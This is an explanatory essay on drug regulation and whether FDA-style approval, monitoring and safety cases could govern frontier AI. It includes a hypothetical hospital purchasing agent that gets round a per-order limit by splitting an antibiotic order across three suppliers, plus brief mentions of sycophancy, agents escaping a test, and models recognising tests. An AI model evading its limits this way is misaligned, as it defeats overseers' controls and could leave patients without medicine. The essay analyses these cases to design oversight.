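The company then applies for approval, normally with results from two large controlled trials. Reviewers weigh the benefits against the risks, so they may accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would not accept in a sleeping pill. They approve the drug for a stated use, with a label giving the dose and warnings. Doctors may still prescribe it for other purposes. Gilhooley (2007), in *Vioxx's History*, points out that medical journal articles can increase such prescribing before the FDA has approved the new use.

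### Thalidomide

Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug without any review if the FDA did not act within 60 days. When Frances Kelsey joined the agency in 1960, she was one of only seven full-time and four part-time staff who reviewed every application, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

One of Kelsey's first applications was for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries. At the end of the 60 days, she asked the manufacturer, Merrell, for better evidence because it had not shown that the drug was safe. She did not necessarily think the drug was unsafe. She kept refusing to approve it despite constant pressure from the company. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, as the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

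Kelsey's refusal shows that a demand for proof can protect people from a hazard nobody has foreseen. She could reject weak evidence without first thinking of birth defects. Her refusal kept the drug off the American market until the hazard was known, but it was doctors elsewhere who discovered it, in their own patients. If every country had refused, researchers would have had to find the problem in pregnant animals or in a small trial.

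The protection was also incomplete, because Merrell had already given thalidomide to about 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge. According to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, about 20,000 Americans took it in what amounted to an unregulated trial. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links the drug to 17 births of deformed babies in the United States.

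Congress changed the law in October 1962 so that a company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, even if the FDA misses its deadline for deciding. The company must also prove in well-controlled studies that the drug works, and report serious side effects after the drug goes on sale.

Stricter approval makes patients wait longer for drugs that would help them. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and done consumers more harm than good.

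### What trials and voluntary reports miss

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in trials, there is only a 26% chance of seeing a case. By the rule of three, a trial of that size reliably reveals only reactions that affect at least one patient in 1,000. The Hospitalist reports that most trials used for FDA approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

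It is even harder to detect a drug that makes a common illness slightly more common. Suppose 1% of elderly patients have a heart attack each year, and a drug raises that to 1.5%. In a one-year trial with 1,500 patients in each group, researchers would expect 15 heart attacks without the drug and 22 or 23 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a million elderly patients took the drug, it would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year.

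Once a drug is on sale, doctors and patients can report suspected reactions, and FDA staff look for patterns in the reports. Most reactions are never reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached an official reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and it was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, cite earlier evidence that under-reporting is strongly related to health professionals' knowledge and beliefs about reporting.

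Even so, a few reports can be enough to expose an unusual reaction. If a million people took the drug that damages livers, about 100 would suffer liver failure, and doctors might report six of those cases. Sudden liver failure is rare enough that six reports about one new drug could prompt an investigation. The 5,000 heart attacks might go unnoticed, because doctors have little reason to suspect a drug when an elderly patient has a heart attack.

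### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx caused this second kind of harm. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and Merck sold it for arthritis as a drug easier on the stomach than older painkillers. More than 80 million people had taken it by the time Merck withdrew it in September 2004, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

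The first strong warning came from the VIGOR trial, in which Merck compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach and bowel problems, but patients taking it had more heart attacks. The rates were 0.5% with Vioxx and 0.1% with naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* The trial had no placebo group, so researchers could not tell whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. They suggested that naproxen was protective, but to explain the whole difference, it would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

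The FDA received these results in June 2000. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged it to request another safety trial, but it asked only for precautions on the label. From April 2002, the label carried a warning about heart attacks and strokes. A placebo-controlled trial of whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel settled the question in September 2004, when it showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attack and stroke after 18 months of treatment.

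That trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes for every 1,000 patients. Moslemzadeh and colleagues apply this rate to all 80 million users, which gives a possible 1.3 million extra cases. The true number is probably lower, since many people must have taken Vioxx only briefly. In the same researchers' British data, the risk was clearly higher only for patients who had taken it continuously for more than three months.

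They also asked whether medical records could have revealed the danger sooner. First they compared Vioxx users who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not, and found a higher risk among current users after the drug had been on sale for three years. Then they compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the illness with that patient's use in earlier months, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, and found a higher risk after two years.

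The two-year result may be too optimistic. More people start taking a new drug as time passes, so patients were more likely to be on Vioxx in later months whether or not it harmed them. The researchers also knew which drug and which illnesses to examine.

Vioxx stayed on sale for so long partly because the FDA had few options between a label change and withdrawal. It could ask companies for further studies but had no clear power to require them, and hundreds of promised studies remained unfinished, according to American Medical News (2007). But for Vioxx, the FDA did not even ask for the trial that scientists wanted. In 2006, GAO's *Drug Safety* found that the agency lacked clear and effective processes for making decisions about drugs already on sale.

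Funding also favoured approval over monitoring. From 1992, drug companies paid fees to speed up the FDA's work, and Congress at first allowed the agency to spend them only on reviewing new drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)* (2010) reports that the average review time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months in 1994, but that many people saw an imbalance between the resources for reviewing drugs and for monitoring them.

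### Stronger powers after approval

In 2007, Congress responded to Vioxx and other drug safety problems by giving the FDA new powers. The agency can now order a company to do further studies, change a label or restrict how a drug reaches patients, and companies that disobey face financial penalties, as Ropes & Gray's *Congress Passes Food and Drug Administration Amendments of 2007* (2007) explains. Congress also gave the agency $225 million from company fees to spend on drug safety over five years, and told it to look for harms actively instead of waiting for reports.

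The result was Sentinel, a monitoring system based mainly on health insurance records. The insurers keep their own data. Sentinel's researchers send each insurer the same program, and the insurers run it and return only summary results. In October 2025 the system was collecting new data on 138.7 million people, according to the Sentinel Initiative (2025). Researchers can compare people who take a drug with similar people who don't, and so detect a harm that no doctor has connected with the drug.

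Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) describes a case in which the FDA used reports and records together. A doctor published a report of dangerously low blood sugar in a baby taking nadolol, a beta-blocker. The FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often they developed low blood sugar, then approved new warnings. From 2022 to 2024, Sentinel studies contributed to four label changes and one withdrawal. In 17 other studies, the FDA concluded that no action was needed.

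The FDA also uses Sentinel to search for harms nobody suspects, but has found little so far. Most results have matched what the trials had already shown. Two searches produced alerts, and the FDA decided that neither justified further investigation. The drugs may have been as safe as they had seemed, or insurance records may lack the medical detail needed to show otherwise. Between 2016 and 2024, the FDA judged the system inadequate for more than half of the safety questions it considered.

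The FDA can order a company to do a study only after deciding that the question cannot be answered with voluntary reports and Sentinel. It can order a clinical trial only after deciding that a study of patients in ordinary care would not be enough. These steps save money and spare patients unnecessary trials, but they can delay the strongest evidence.

Restrictions can let patients use a drug that would otherwise be too dangerous. Clozapine treats schizophrenia that other drugs have failed to control, but it can sharply reduce the white blood cells that fight infection. Starting in 2015, a single programme required regular blood tests for patients taking clozapine. Later surveillance can justify loosening such rules as well as tightening them. The FDA ended the programme in June 2025 after reviewing new evidence, including Sentinel data on whether patients were having the tests.

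| Stage | People observed | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | None | Poisonous effects and dangerous doses | Reactions that occur only in humans |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Common, immediate side effects | Uncommon or delayed harms |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Early signs of benefit and fairly common side effects | Uncommon harms |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Benefits, and harms affecting about one patient in 1,000 in the largest trials | Rarer or slower harms |
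| Voluntary reports | Anyone who takes the drug | Rare, distinctive illnesses | Small increases in common illnesses |
| Sentinel | More than 100 million | Increases in illnesses that insurers record | Harms that need detailed medical records |
| Required studies | Often several thousand | Whether a suspected harm is real | Harms nobody suspects |

### How often problems emerge after approval

Nicholas Downing and his co-authors (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to their abstract, reproduced in the PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*, they counted later withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and public safety announcements. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one of these events. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

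Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. For most of the affected drugs, the FDA had learned something doctors needed to know but had not concluded that it should never have approved the drug. The study counts only harms that the FDA recognised and acted on, so a drug with no events may be safe or may have harmed people without anyone noticing.

Drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later events, which suggests that hurried reviews miss problems. But drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. The drugs reviewed fastest may have had clearer evidence, so these figures don't show that speed alone is to blame.

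Some problems take much longer to appear. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or leaving the market within 25 years.

### Accelerated approval

Since 1992 the FDA has let some drugs reach patients earlier on the condition that companies provide further evidence later. It introduced this policy, called accelerated approval, when people with AIDS were dying while they waited for new treatments. A company can win approval by showing that a drug has an effect likely to predict a benefit, such as shrinking a tumour, before it shows that patients live longer or feel better. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails to confirm it.

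*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 33 later received ordinary approval, 11 left the market, and eight still had only accelerated approval. The FDA took some later safety action on 36 of the 52, or 69%. Most of these actions were ordinary new warnings, which Downing's team did not count, so the figure is not directly comparable to their 32%. Downing's team did find that drugs with accelerated approval had later safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs.

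The exchange works badly when the confirmatory trial runs late. A company can sell the drug in the meantime, so it has little financial reason to hurry. Approval also makes the trial harder to carry out, because patients who can get the drug from a doctor may not want to risk a placebo.

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Results from the trial meant to confirm its benefit did not come out until 2019, and they showed none. In 2020 FDA officials proposed withdrawing the drug, but the manufacturer contested this, and Makena stayed on sale until April 2023. In late 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and made withdrawal quicker.

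### Why the combination works

The FDA can demand evidence because it controls sales. A company must answer the agency's questions before it can sell a drug, and after approval it has a valuable product to lose. Most of the harm thalidomide did in the United States came from pills that Merrell gave to doctors as a trial, which this control did not cover.

A drug also stays the same. Every tablet should contain the same chemical in the same dose as the tablets in the trials, and the FDA inspects factories to check. Evidence from the first thousand patients therefore still applies to the millionth, and researchers can combine years of records to find a rare harm. A harm is harder to find if it appears long after treatment. Doctors began giving pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES in the 1940s, but researchers didn't link it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters until 1971.

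Most drugs can harm only the people who take them, or their unborn children. One patient's bad reaction does not cause another's, so harm usually accumulates case by case, and regulators have a chance to stop a dangerous drug before everyone who might take it has done so. They can also compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. The total harm can still be very large if the drug is popular and the warning comes late, as happened with Vioxx.

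Finally, the FDA can take a drug off the market. This doesn't help people who already have permanent damage, but it prevents most new cases of harm because pharmacies stop supplying the drug and it soon leaves patients' bodies.

Antibiotics are an exception because using them encourages the spread of resistant bacteria, which can infect people who never took the drug. Comparing patients who did and did not take an antibiotic will miss much of that harm, and withdrawing the drug will not remove the resistant bacteria already circulating.

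## Would the drug model work for frontier AI?

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Congress that AI needed a regulator like the FDA to weigh risks and benefits before large-scale deployment. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for such a regulator, lists the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among the idea's public supporters.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how such a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage. The power to refuse improves the testing. A company that needs permission runs more tests than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods, because poor evidence could block a launch and because it knows it will need permission again for its next product. Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell doubt that this would work for frontier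 AI yet, but they don't rule it out.

### What would correspond to a drug?

The FDA approves a molecule that is the same in every tablet, but it is less obvious what an AI regulator would approve. The hospital purchasing agent consists of a model, its developer's instructions, and access to email and payments. A hospital can change what the agent is able to do by connecting it to another supplier, without changing the model. Carpenter and Ezell point out that other companies can retrain a model or build new software around it, so a regulator would struggle to say when a product is new. Evidence would also be difficult to pool, because a thousand companies may be running slightly different systems.

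In a May 2026 letter to the White House, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) suggested selecting developers for review instead of individual models. This would avoid some arguments about versions, though reviewers would still have to decide which of a developer's systems to test.

Doctors may prescribe a drug for uses beyond the approved one, which is tolerable partly because they are professionally trained and patients can sue them. Similar professions and legal rules are only beginning to develop for AI. If a regulator approved a model for writing software, a customer could use it for something else, such as buying antibiotics, without a professional's authorization. The developer of a hosted model can enforce some limits on its use, as OpenAI does by restricting Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features, and a regulator could make such limits a condition of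 approval.

The closest thing to a drug trial is an experiment that compares people working with and without a model, like the one with 153 novices in a laboratory. Choosing what to measure, which drug researchers call the endpoint, is harder. Researchers testing a heart drug can count heart attacks, but nobody can run a trial that counts engineered pandemics, so an AI regulator would need a substitute, such as a score on biology questions.

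The FDA also uses substitute measures, and in some areas of medicine it approves most or all new drugs on that basis. But a later trial can show that a drug has no real benefit, as happened with Makena. Nobody could deliberately test whether an AI model's low score on a biology test prevents pandemics, so a regulator might rely on a misleading score for years without finding out.

Incident reports would take the place of adverse event reports. AI developers have an advantage in collecting them, because a company that hosts its own model can record every session, whereas the FDA never hears about most drug reactions. But these records cover only what happens in the session. The purchasing agents' logs would show forty large orders for an antibiotic, but they wouldn't show that patients elsewhere went without it.

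Recalling a frontier model could be much easier than recalling a drug, or impossible, depending on how the model was released. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine for strep throat that contained a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze. The company had tested the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. *Certified Safe* says the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the medicine, and more than 100 people had died by the time they finished. A developer can switch off a hosted model the same day, but nobody could collect every copy of a model whose weights had been published.

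### Carpenter and Ezell's doubts

The lack of a good endpoint is part of a larger problem. Drug reviewers usually know where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have spent decades learning to detect liver damage and estimate its probability. With AI, experts can name some harms but can't estimate their probabilities, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

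Frances Kelsey could reject weak evidence about thalidomide without foreseeing birth defects, but she asked for kinds of evidence that pharmacologists already understood. An AI regulator could reject a careless application in the same way, but would find it harder to say what evidence a good application should contain.

Harm from AI can also spread to people who never used the product, and across borders. One country's weak rules could therefore endanger people elsewhere, so international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, whereas someone might steal a model that a regulator had rejected. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run. They also note that competition between countries does not always weaken standards. Europe once regulated drugs less strictly than the United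 States but later moved towards the American approach.

Regulators also need to know what companies are doing. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face far less oversight than banks. Even the FDA has trouble making companies keep their promises. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator might at least be able to detect large training runs from the computing power they use.

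Carpenter and Ezell would let regulation develop in stages. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect products already on sale and remove them, and regulators gained the power to refuse a drug decades later. Registration, incident reports and better tests could teach officials how to define an AI product and which results matter. Regulators would then be learning from incidents, with the usual weakness that stronger rules may come only after serious harm. Congress passed the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 after disasters, and Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst AI risks might leave people in a situation that is hard to escape.

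### A plan borrowed from aircraft

The AI Now Institute (2024), a research organisation, held discussions about what AI policy could learn from the FDA. Many participants decided that AI did not need an FDA "in that exact form". The institute still argues that testing before sale can benefit an industry as well as the public, and credits the FDA with helping to turn a trade full of quack remedies into a market that patients trust. It warns that an AI regulator would need adequate powers, would have to defend them in court, and might fall under the influence of the companies it regulates.

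*Certified Safe* prefers to copy the FAA's certification of aircraft. Its process has four steps.

1. Before training a model that will use more than a set amount of computing power, a company applies for permission. It describes the model, predicts how its abilities will develop and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
2. While the regulator monitors training, it lists the requirements for release. The company plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
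3. After training, the company carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" with the conditions of release and the safety measures that must continue.

The predictions are a useful addition for handling novel hazards. If a model is far more capable halfway through training than its developer predicted, the regulator has a reason to stop and investigate, even if it cannot say what might go wrong.

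The plan acknowledges several difficulties. A company might use a model internally without permission, and a threshold based on computing power might catch harmless models. The regulator would also need a comprehensive list of requirements, with a reliable experiment for each. That is the same difficulty as writing a complete list of hazards for a safety case, except that the regulator has to do it.

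### Approving changes in advance

The FDA already has a way to approve AI products that keep changing. The maker of a medical device normally has to return to the agency before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In late 2022 Congress let makers get the agency's approval for some changes in advance, and FDA guidance from December 2024 explains how to do this for devices that use AI. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" describing the changes, how it will make and test them, and its assessment of their risks and benefits.

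Suppose a program looks for strokes in brain scans, and its maker expects to retrain it on scans from new machines. The plan might require each new version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a set of scans that weren't used to train it, and to do no worse than the old version on any brand of machine. If a version passes, the maker can send it to hospitals without another application. The maker has to apply again if it wants the program to look for tumours too, because that is a new use.

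A frontier developer could have a similar plan. The plan might let it update its filters every day as long as they still blocked a fixed share of harmful requests, but require a new review before it gave the model access to bank accounts. This would largely answer the complaint that every update makes the approval outdated.

The method suits a stroke detector because the program performs one task and people agree on how to measure its performance. A general-purpose model can get worse in ways that nobody thought to test for in the plan. The update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering might well have passed the tests in a plan that measured only accuracy and refusals.

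### The 2026 executive order and Claude Fable 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that gave the government a role in reviewing frontier models before release. It told agencies to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners. The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

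In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, this was testing without the power to refuse. The government soon used a different power, export controls, to block access to two models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to prevent all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, though the company believed officials had learned of a way round its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone.

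The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the result "a licensing system in disguise". Nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough to return. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, without published reasons that it or independent scientists could challenge. Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but says the FDA at least must base its decisions on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers that Congress has defined.

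Cato is right that standards are missing, but it blames the wrong process. It describes the restriction as part of the evaluation system created by the June order, although the agencies had until 1 August to design that system. Cato also expects the government to punish companies that refuse testing. But Anthropic says it had worked with officials to test the model, and that they had assured it the model was safe. If so, the danger for companies is that cooperating doesn't protect them. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

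The framework for voluntary reviews met its deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials had shown it to selected companies but largely left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than 25 other groups asked Trump to publish it. It was still unpublished the next day, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

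Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer who saw them could train its model to pass. The letter accepts that officials may need to withhold some parts and asks them to disclose the standards, requirements and procedure. Similarly, the FDA tells drug companies what kind of evidence it wants while protecting their trade secrets.

### Delay, capture and the advantage to large firms

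Requiring approval can keep a useful model from people who need it, including engineers who would use it to repair security flaws. A draft of the June order allowed the government up to 90 days for review, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. At the rate Anthropic was releasing models, one could have been close to replacement by the end of a 90-day review. A 30-day review is easier to accept and long enough for automated tests, but too short for a study like the laboratory trial.

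Some members of Congress want to make reviews compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November. The bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a covered model, extendable by another 30, and let the developer go ahead if the government missed the deadline. The 1938 drug law had a similar rule, with the same total of 60 days, and Congress abolished it after thalidomide. A deadline protects developers from an idle regulator, but if the NSA had too few experts, unsafe models could get through because nobody had finished checking them.

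Critics also fear that a regulator would come to serve the companies it regulates, or the politicians who appoint its staff. A secret framework makes capture by companies more likely, because only the largest companies can influence rules that others have not seen. Anthropic has proposed a safeguard against political misuse in a draft bill. Only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Requiring a judge's approval would make retaliation harder. But the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, so it could not block a model over a danger that nobody had foreseen.

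Compliance costs could favour large firms even under an honest regulator. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI proposes applying mandatory national rules only to the few well-funded laboratories that build the most capable models. It wants common testing and independent assessment, and argues that public rules would reduce the concentration of power because frontier companies now largely set their own. Exempting small developers would remove most of their disadvantage, but a growing company would still become subject to the rules just as it began to compete with OpenAI, which already has the staff to handle them. OpenAI evidently thinks it can live with compulsory testing, but its support doesn't show that future rivals could.

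### Harm before release and after publication

Approval before sale would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during internal testing. The FDA also controls trials on people, so an AI regulator that copied the drug model properly would need some control over risky training and testing. *Certified Safe* proposes this control in the form of required permission before training. The American AI Security Act lacks it because its reviews come before a model's first release or after substantial changes.

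Legislators can miss this even when responding to the breach. Two days after OpenAI admitted its role, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a dangerous system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to other people. Either limit could have excluded the Hugging Face breach.

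Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them, and users can remove safeguards that the regulator relied on when it approved the model. The regulator would therefore have to judge the most dangerous version that somebody could make, which is much harder than judging the version submitted. And even if an American regulator refused to approve a model, Americans could still download a similar one published abroad.

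### The federal rules in December 2026

No federal law yet requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The main options differ in when the government could act and how it could stop a model.

| | When it applies | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Before release, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under the order itself |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Before release and after substantial changes | The NSA, whose recommendations the developer must generally carry out first |
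| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | After certain incidents | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Anthropic's draft bill | When a model poses a severe, near-term risk of a listed kind | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The White House has concentrated on its voluntary accord with six technology companies. At a 3 December meeting, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will aim to have independent board committees meet to review their compliance.

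Congress may go further after Democrats take control of both houses in January. Members of both parties support rules for frontier models, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain. A federal law could also remove some existing protection. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding new duties on AI incident reporting and outside audits. In November one of its sponsors proposed keeping state laws stricter than the federal rules, but she had not yet published the revised text.

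## Which hazards should each approach govern?

The FDA combines the two approaches by approving a drug and then monitoring it. Engineers have tried to connect them more closely by writing safety arguments and specifying in advance which observations would show them to be wrong.

### Safety cases that reopen after a warning

In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and her colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases" for frontier AI, in which the developer ties the claims in a safety case to live measurements called safety performance indicators. If a measurement crosses its limit, the developer has to reopen the argument. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) summarise the scheme in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* had already set out the idea in 2015, with an example from aviation.

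UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles, already requires such indicators. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that each indicator has a threshold and belongs to a particular claim. For the claim that a car keeps a safe distance from cyclists, a "lagging" indicator might count collisions with cyclists, and a "leading" one might count the times the car passes within a metre of a cyclist. The standard doesn't allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone, because its engineers would then learn only from crashes.

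A breach means the claim is false, even if nobody got hurt. Engineers then look for the cause and respond in proportion to the added risk. They might slow the cars down, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, take the whole fleet off the road.

UL 4600 also strongly recommends measuring safety culture, so a safety case can include claims about the company as well as the car. Feakins and colleagues want the same for AI. They criticise a suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems, arguing that a more capable system is more likely to need a careful organisation around it.

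A claim can be false while its indicator looks normal, and a warning may come too late. In a large safety case, engineers can also monitor only some of the claims. Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If people are harmed while every indicator for the lower-level claims looks normal, the set of indicators has missed something. This check could reveal an unlisted hazard, but only after the hazard has hurt someone.

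### A near miss with the purchasing agent

Suppose the developer of the hospital purchasing agent adopts this method. Ordinary software rejects any order for more than two weeks' supply of a drug, and the hospitals approve the agent based on three claims.

| Claim | Indicator | The argument reopens if |
|---|---|---|
| No hospital can order more than two weeks' supply of a drug in a fortnight | Total orders, added up from suppliers' records | Any total exceeds two weeks' supply |
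| Pharmacists catch wrong orders | Share of planted errors that they catch | The share falls below 95% |
| The stock count is accurate | Difference between the count and a weekly check of the shelves | The difference exceeds 5% |

An agent tries to order six weeks' supply of an antibiotic, and the software rejects the order. The agent then orders two weeks' supply from each of three suppliers. The software accepts all three orders because it checks each one separately. A pharmacist approves the first two, becomes suspicious at the third and cancels them all, and no patient goes without medicine.

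The pharmacist had to be willing to overrule the agent. Habli and colleagues warn that human oversight suffers in organisations where people do not feel safe disagreeing with an AI system.

The near miss shows that the first claim was false from the start, which the testers missed because they had sent only single large orders. Other claims may depend on it. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes how one change to a safety case can have a "ripple effect" on the rest. The developer had also argued that forty hospitals could take at most 80 hospital-weeks of a drug in one morning, but there is no such maximum if agents can split orders. The daily spending cap still holds because it adds up all of a day's payments.

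The pharmacist reports the event to the developer, which tells the other 39 hospitals and the risk owner the same day. None of the state incident reporting laws would require a report, so the hospitals' contracts must require one. All forty agents then lose the power to place orders but can still draft them, and hospital staff check the fortnight's total before sending each one. This works only if the hospitals have kept enough purchasing staff.

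Before a restart, the developer needs to know why the agent split the order. Lee and colleagues describe a suitable form of argument, in which engineers list competing explanations, test them and show that their correction removes the cause. If the agent mistook the rejection for one supplier's limit, a clearer message might be enough. If it understood the rule and looked for a way round it, the developer should also doubt that its other limits will hold.

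In either case, the developer can change the software to add up orders across all suppliers. People who did not write the correction test it by sending split orders that bypass the agent, so the result doesn't depend on whether the agent can recognise a test. They then run the agent through 300 simulated rejections. If it never gets round the limit, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on how often it would do so in similar conditions, although this bound may not hold if the agent recognises the test. The developer also searches the forty hospitals' past orders for earlier splits. If all this evidence is satisfactory, the risk owner lets one hospital restart, and the others follow two weeks later.

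Nobody had predicted that the agent would split an order. The safety case was still useful, because it contained a claim that the pharmacist's report plainly contradicted. Without that claim, the hospital might have recorded the event as a minor ordering error.

### A rule for assigning hazards

Developers cannot gather this much evidence about every hazard, so they have to decide which ones need it before release. Car engineers grade a hazard by its severity, by how often people are exposed to it and by whether anyone can control it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies that approach to an AI model. A similar rule can separate the hazards that a developer may learn about in use from those it must deal with first. The harm from one failure is roughly

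h × (d + s) + c

where h is the harm done each day, d is the number of days before anyone notices, s is the number of days it then takes to stop the failure, and c is the harm that continues afterwards. Learning from incidents is enough if a cautious estimate of the total is acceptable and people could still use the lesson. Otherwise the developer should show before release that the failure is very unlikely or that something limits the harm.

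The formula shows why detection matters. Suppose a fault in an assistant gives 20 people a day bad advice. If the developer notices after five days and withdraws the assistant a day later, the fault affects 120 people. If nobody notices for a year, it affects 7,320, even if withdrawal still takes only a day. The formula underestimates harms that grow from day to day, such as an infection or a computer worm.

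| Hazard | Severity | Reversibility | Speed | Detectability | What should govern it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted assistant becomes excessively flattering | Usually low for each user | The developer can restore the old version | Harm builds up over days | Good, since many users see it | Learning from incidents |
| Purchasing agents cause a drug shortage | Some patients could die | Hospitals can share stock, but deaths are permanent | Hours to order, weeks to run short | Poor, since each hospital sees only its own orders | A limit on orders shown before release, then learning |
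| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Possibly catastrophic | Nobody can take back the knowledge | Minutes to help, months until an outbreak | Very poor before the outbreak | Demonstration before release |
| Agents escape a test and attack other systems | Low in July 2026, but could be far worse | Partly reversible | Hours or days | Poor in July 2026 | Containment shown before the test, then learning |

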